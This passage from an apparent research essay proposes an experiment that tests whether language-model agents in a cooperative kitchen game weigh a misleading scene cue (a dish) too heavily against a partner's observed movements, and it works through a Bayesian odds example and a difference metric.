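In these results, the language model writes a program before the game and doesn't observe the partner during play, although the program can. This makes shortcuts easier to find, because a researcher can read the code and check whether the choice of direction depends on the dish. However, the coding agents never trained with partners whose habits made a dish a reliable cue, so their success doesn't show that they would avoid relying on one.

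### The missing test

None of these experiments first gives the model a reason to rely on a feature of the scene and then varies that feature while holding the partner's intent fixed. The separating experiment proposed for the ring kitchen could be adapted to do this. The model would read records of earlier games in which a dish on the top counter correctly indicated the partner's direction 90% of the time. It would then be paired with a new partner and shown both the counter and the partner's last few steps.

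The records make the dish real evidence here, so using it isn't always a mistake. Suppose the dish favours clockwise by 9 to 1, but the partner's steps favour counter-clockwise by 99 to 1. If the two clues are independent, the combined odds are 11 to 1 for counter-clockwise, or about 92%. A model that still goes clockwise is giving the dish far too much weight.

The experimenter would show each sequence of steps $m$ with and without the dish and measure

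$$\Delta_{\text{dish}}=P(\text{go clockwise}\mid m,\text{dish})-P(\text{go clockwise}\mid m,\text{no dish})$$

When the steps are clear, this difference should be close to zero. Running the same scenes without earlier games would show whether the model already attached some meaning to the dish, and replacing "dish" with an invented word would test whether the name matters. A second version would train the model by reinforcement learning with partners who leave the dish, as in the web-search study, and then test it without the records.

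*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) found that transformers other than language models failed to infer a partner's policy from past play in OvercookedV2, and it suggests testing language models next. Adding a misleading dish to that benchmark would be a small change.

The experimenter should also ask the model which way its partner is going. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) discusses agents that update their beliefs but don't act on them. If the model names the wrong direction, it has misread its partner, but if it names the right one and still follows the dish, it has failed to act on a correct belief.
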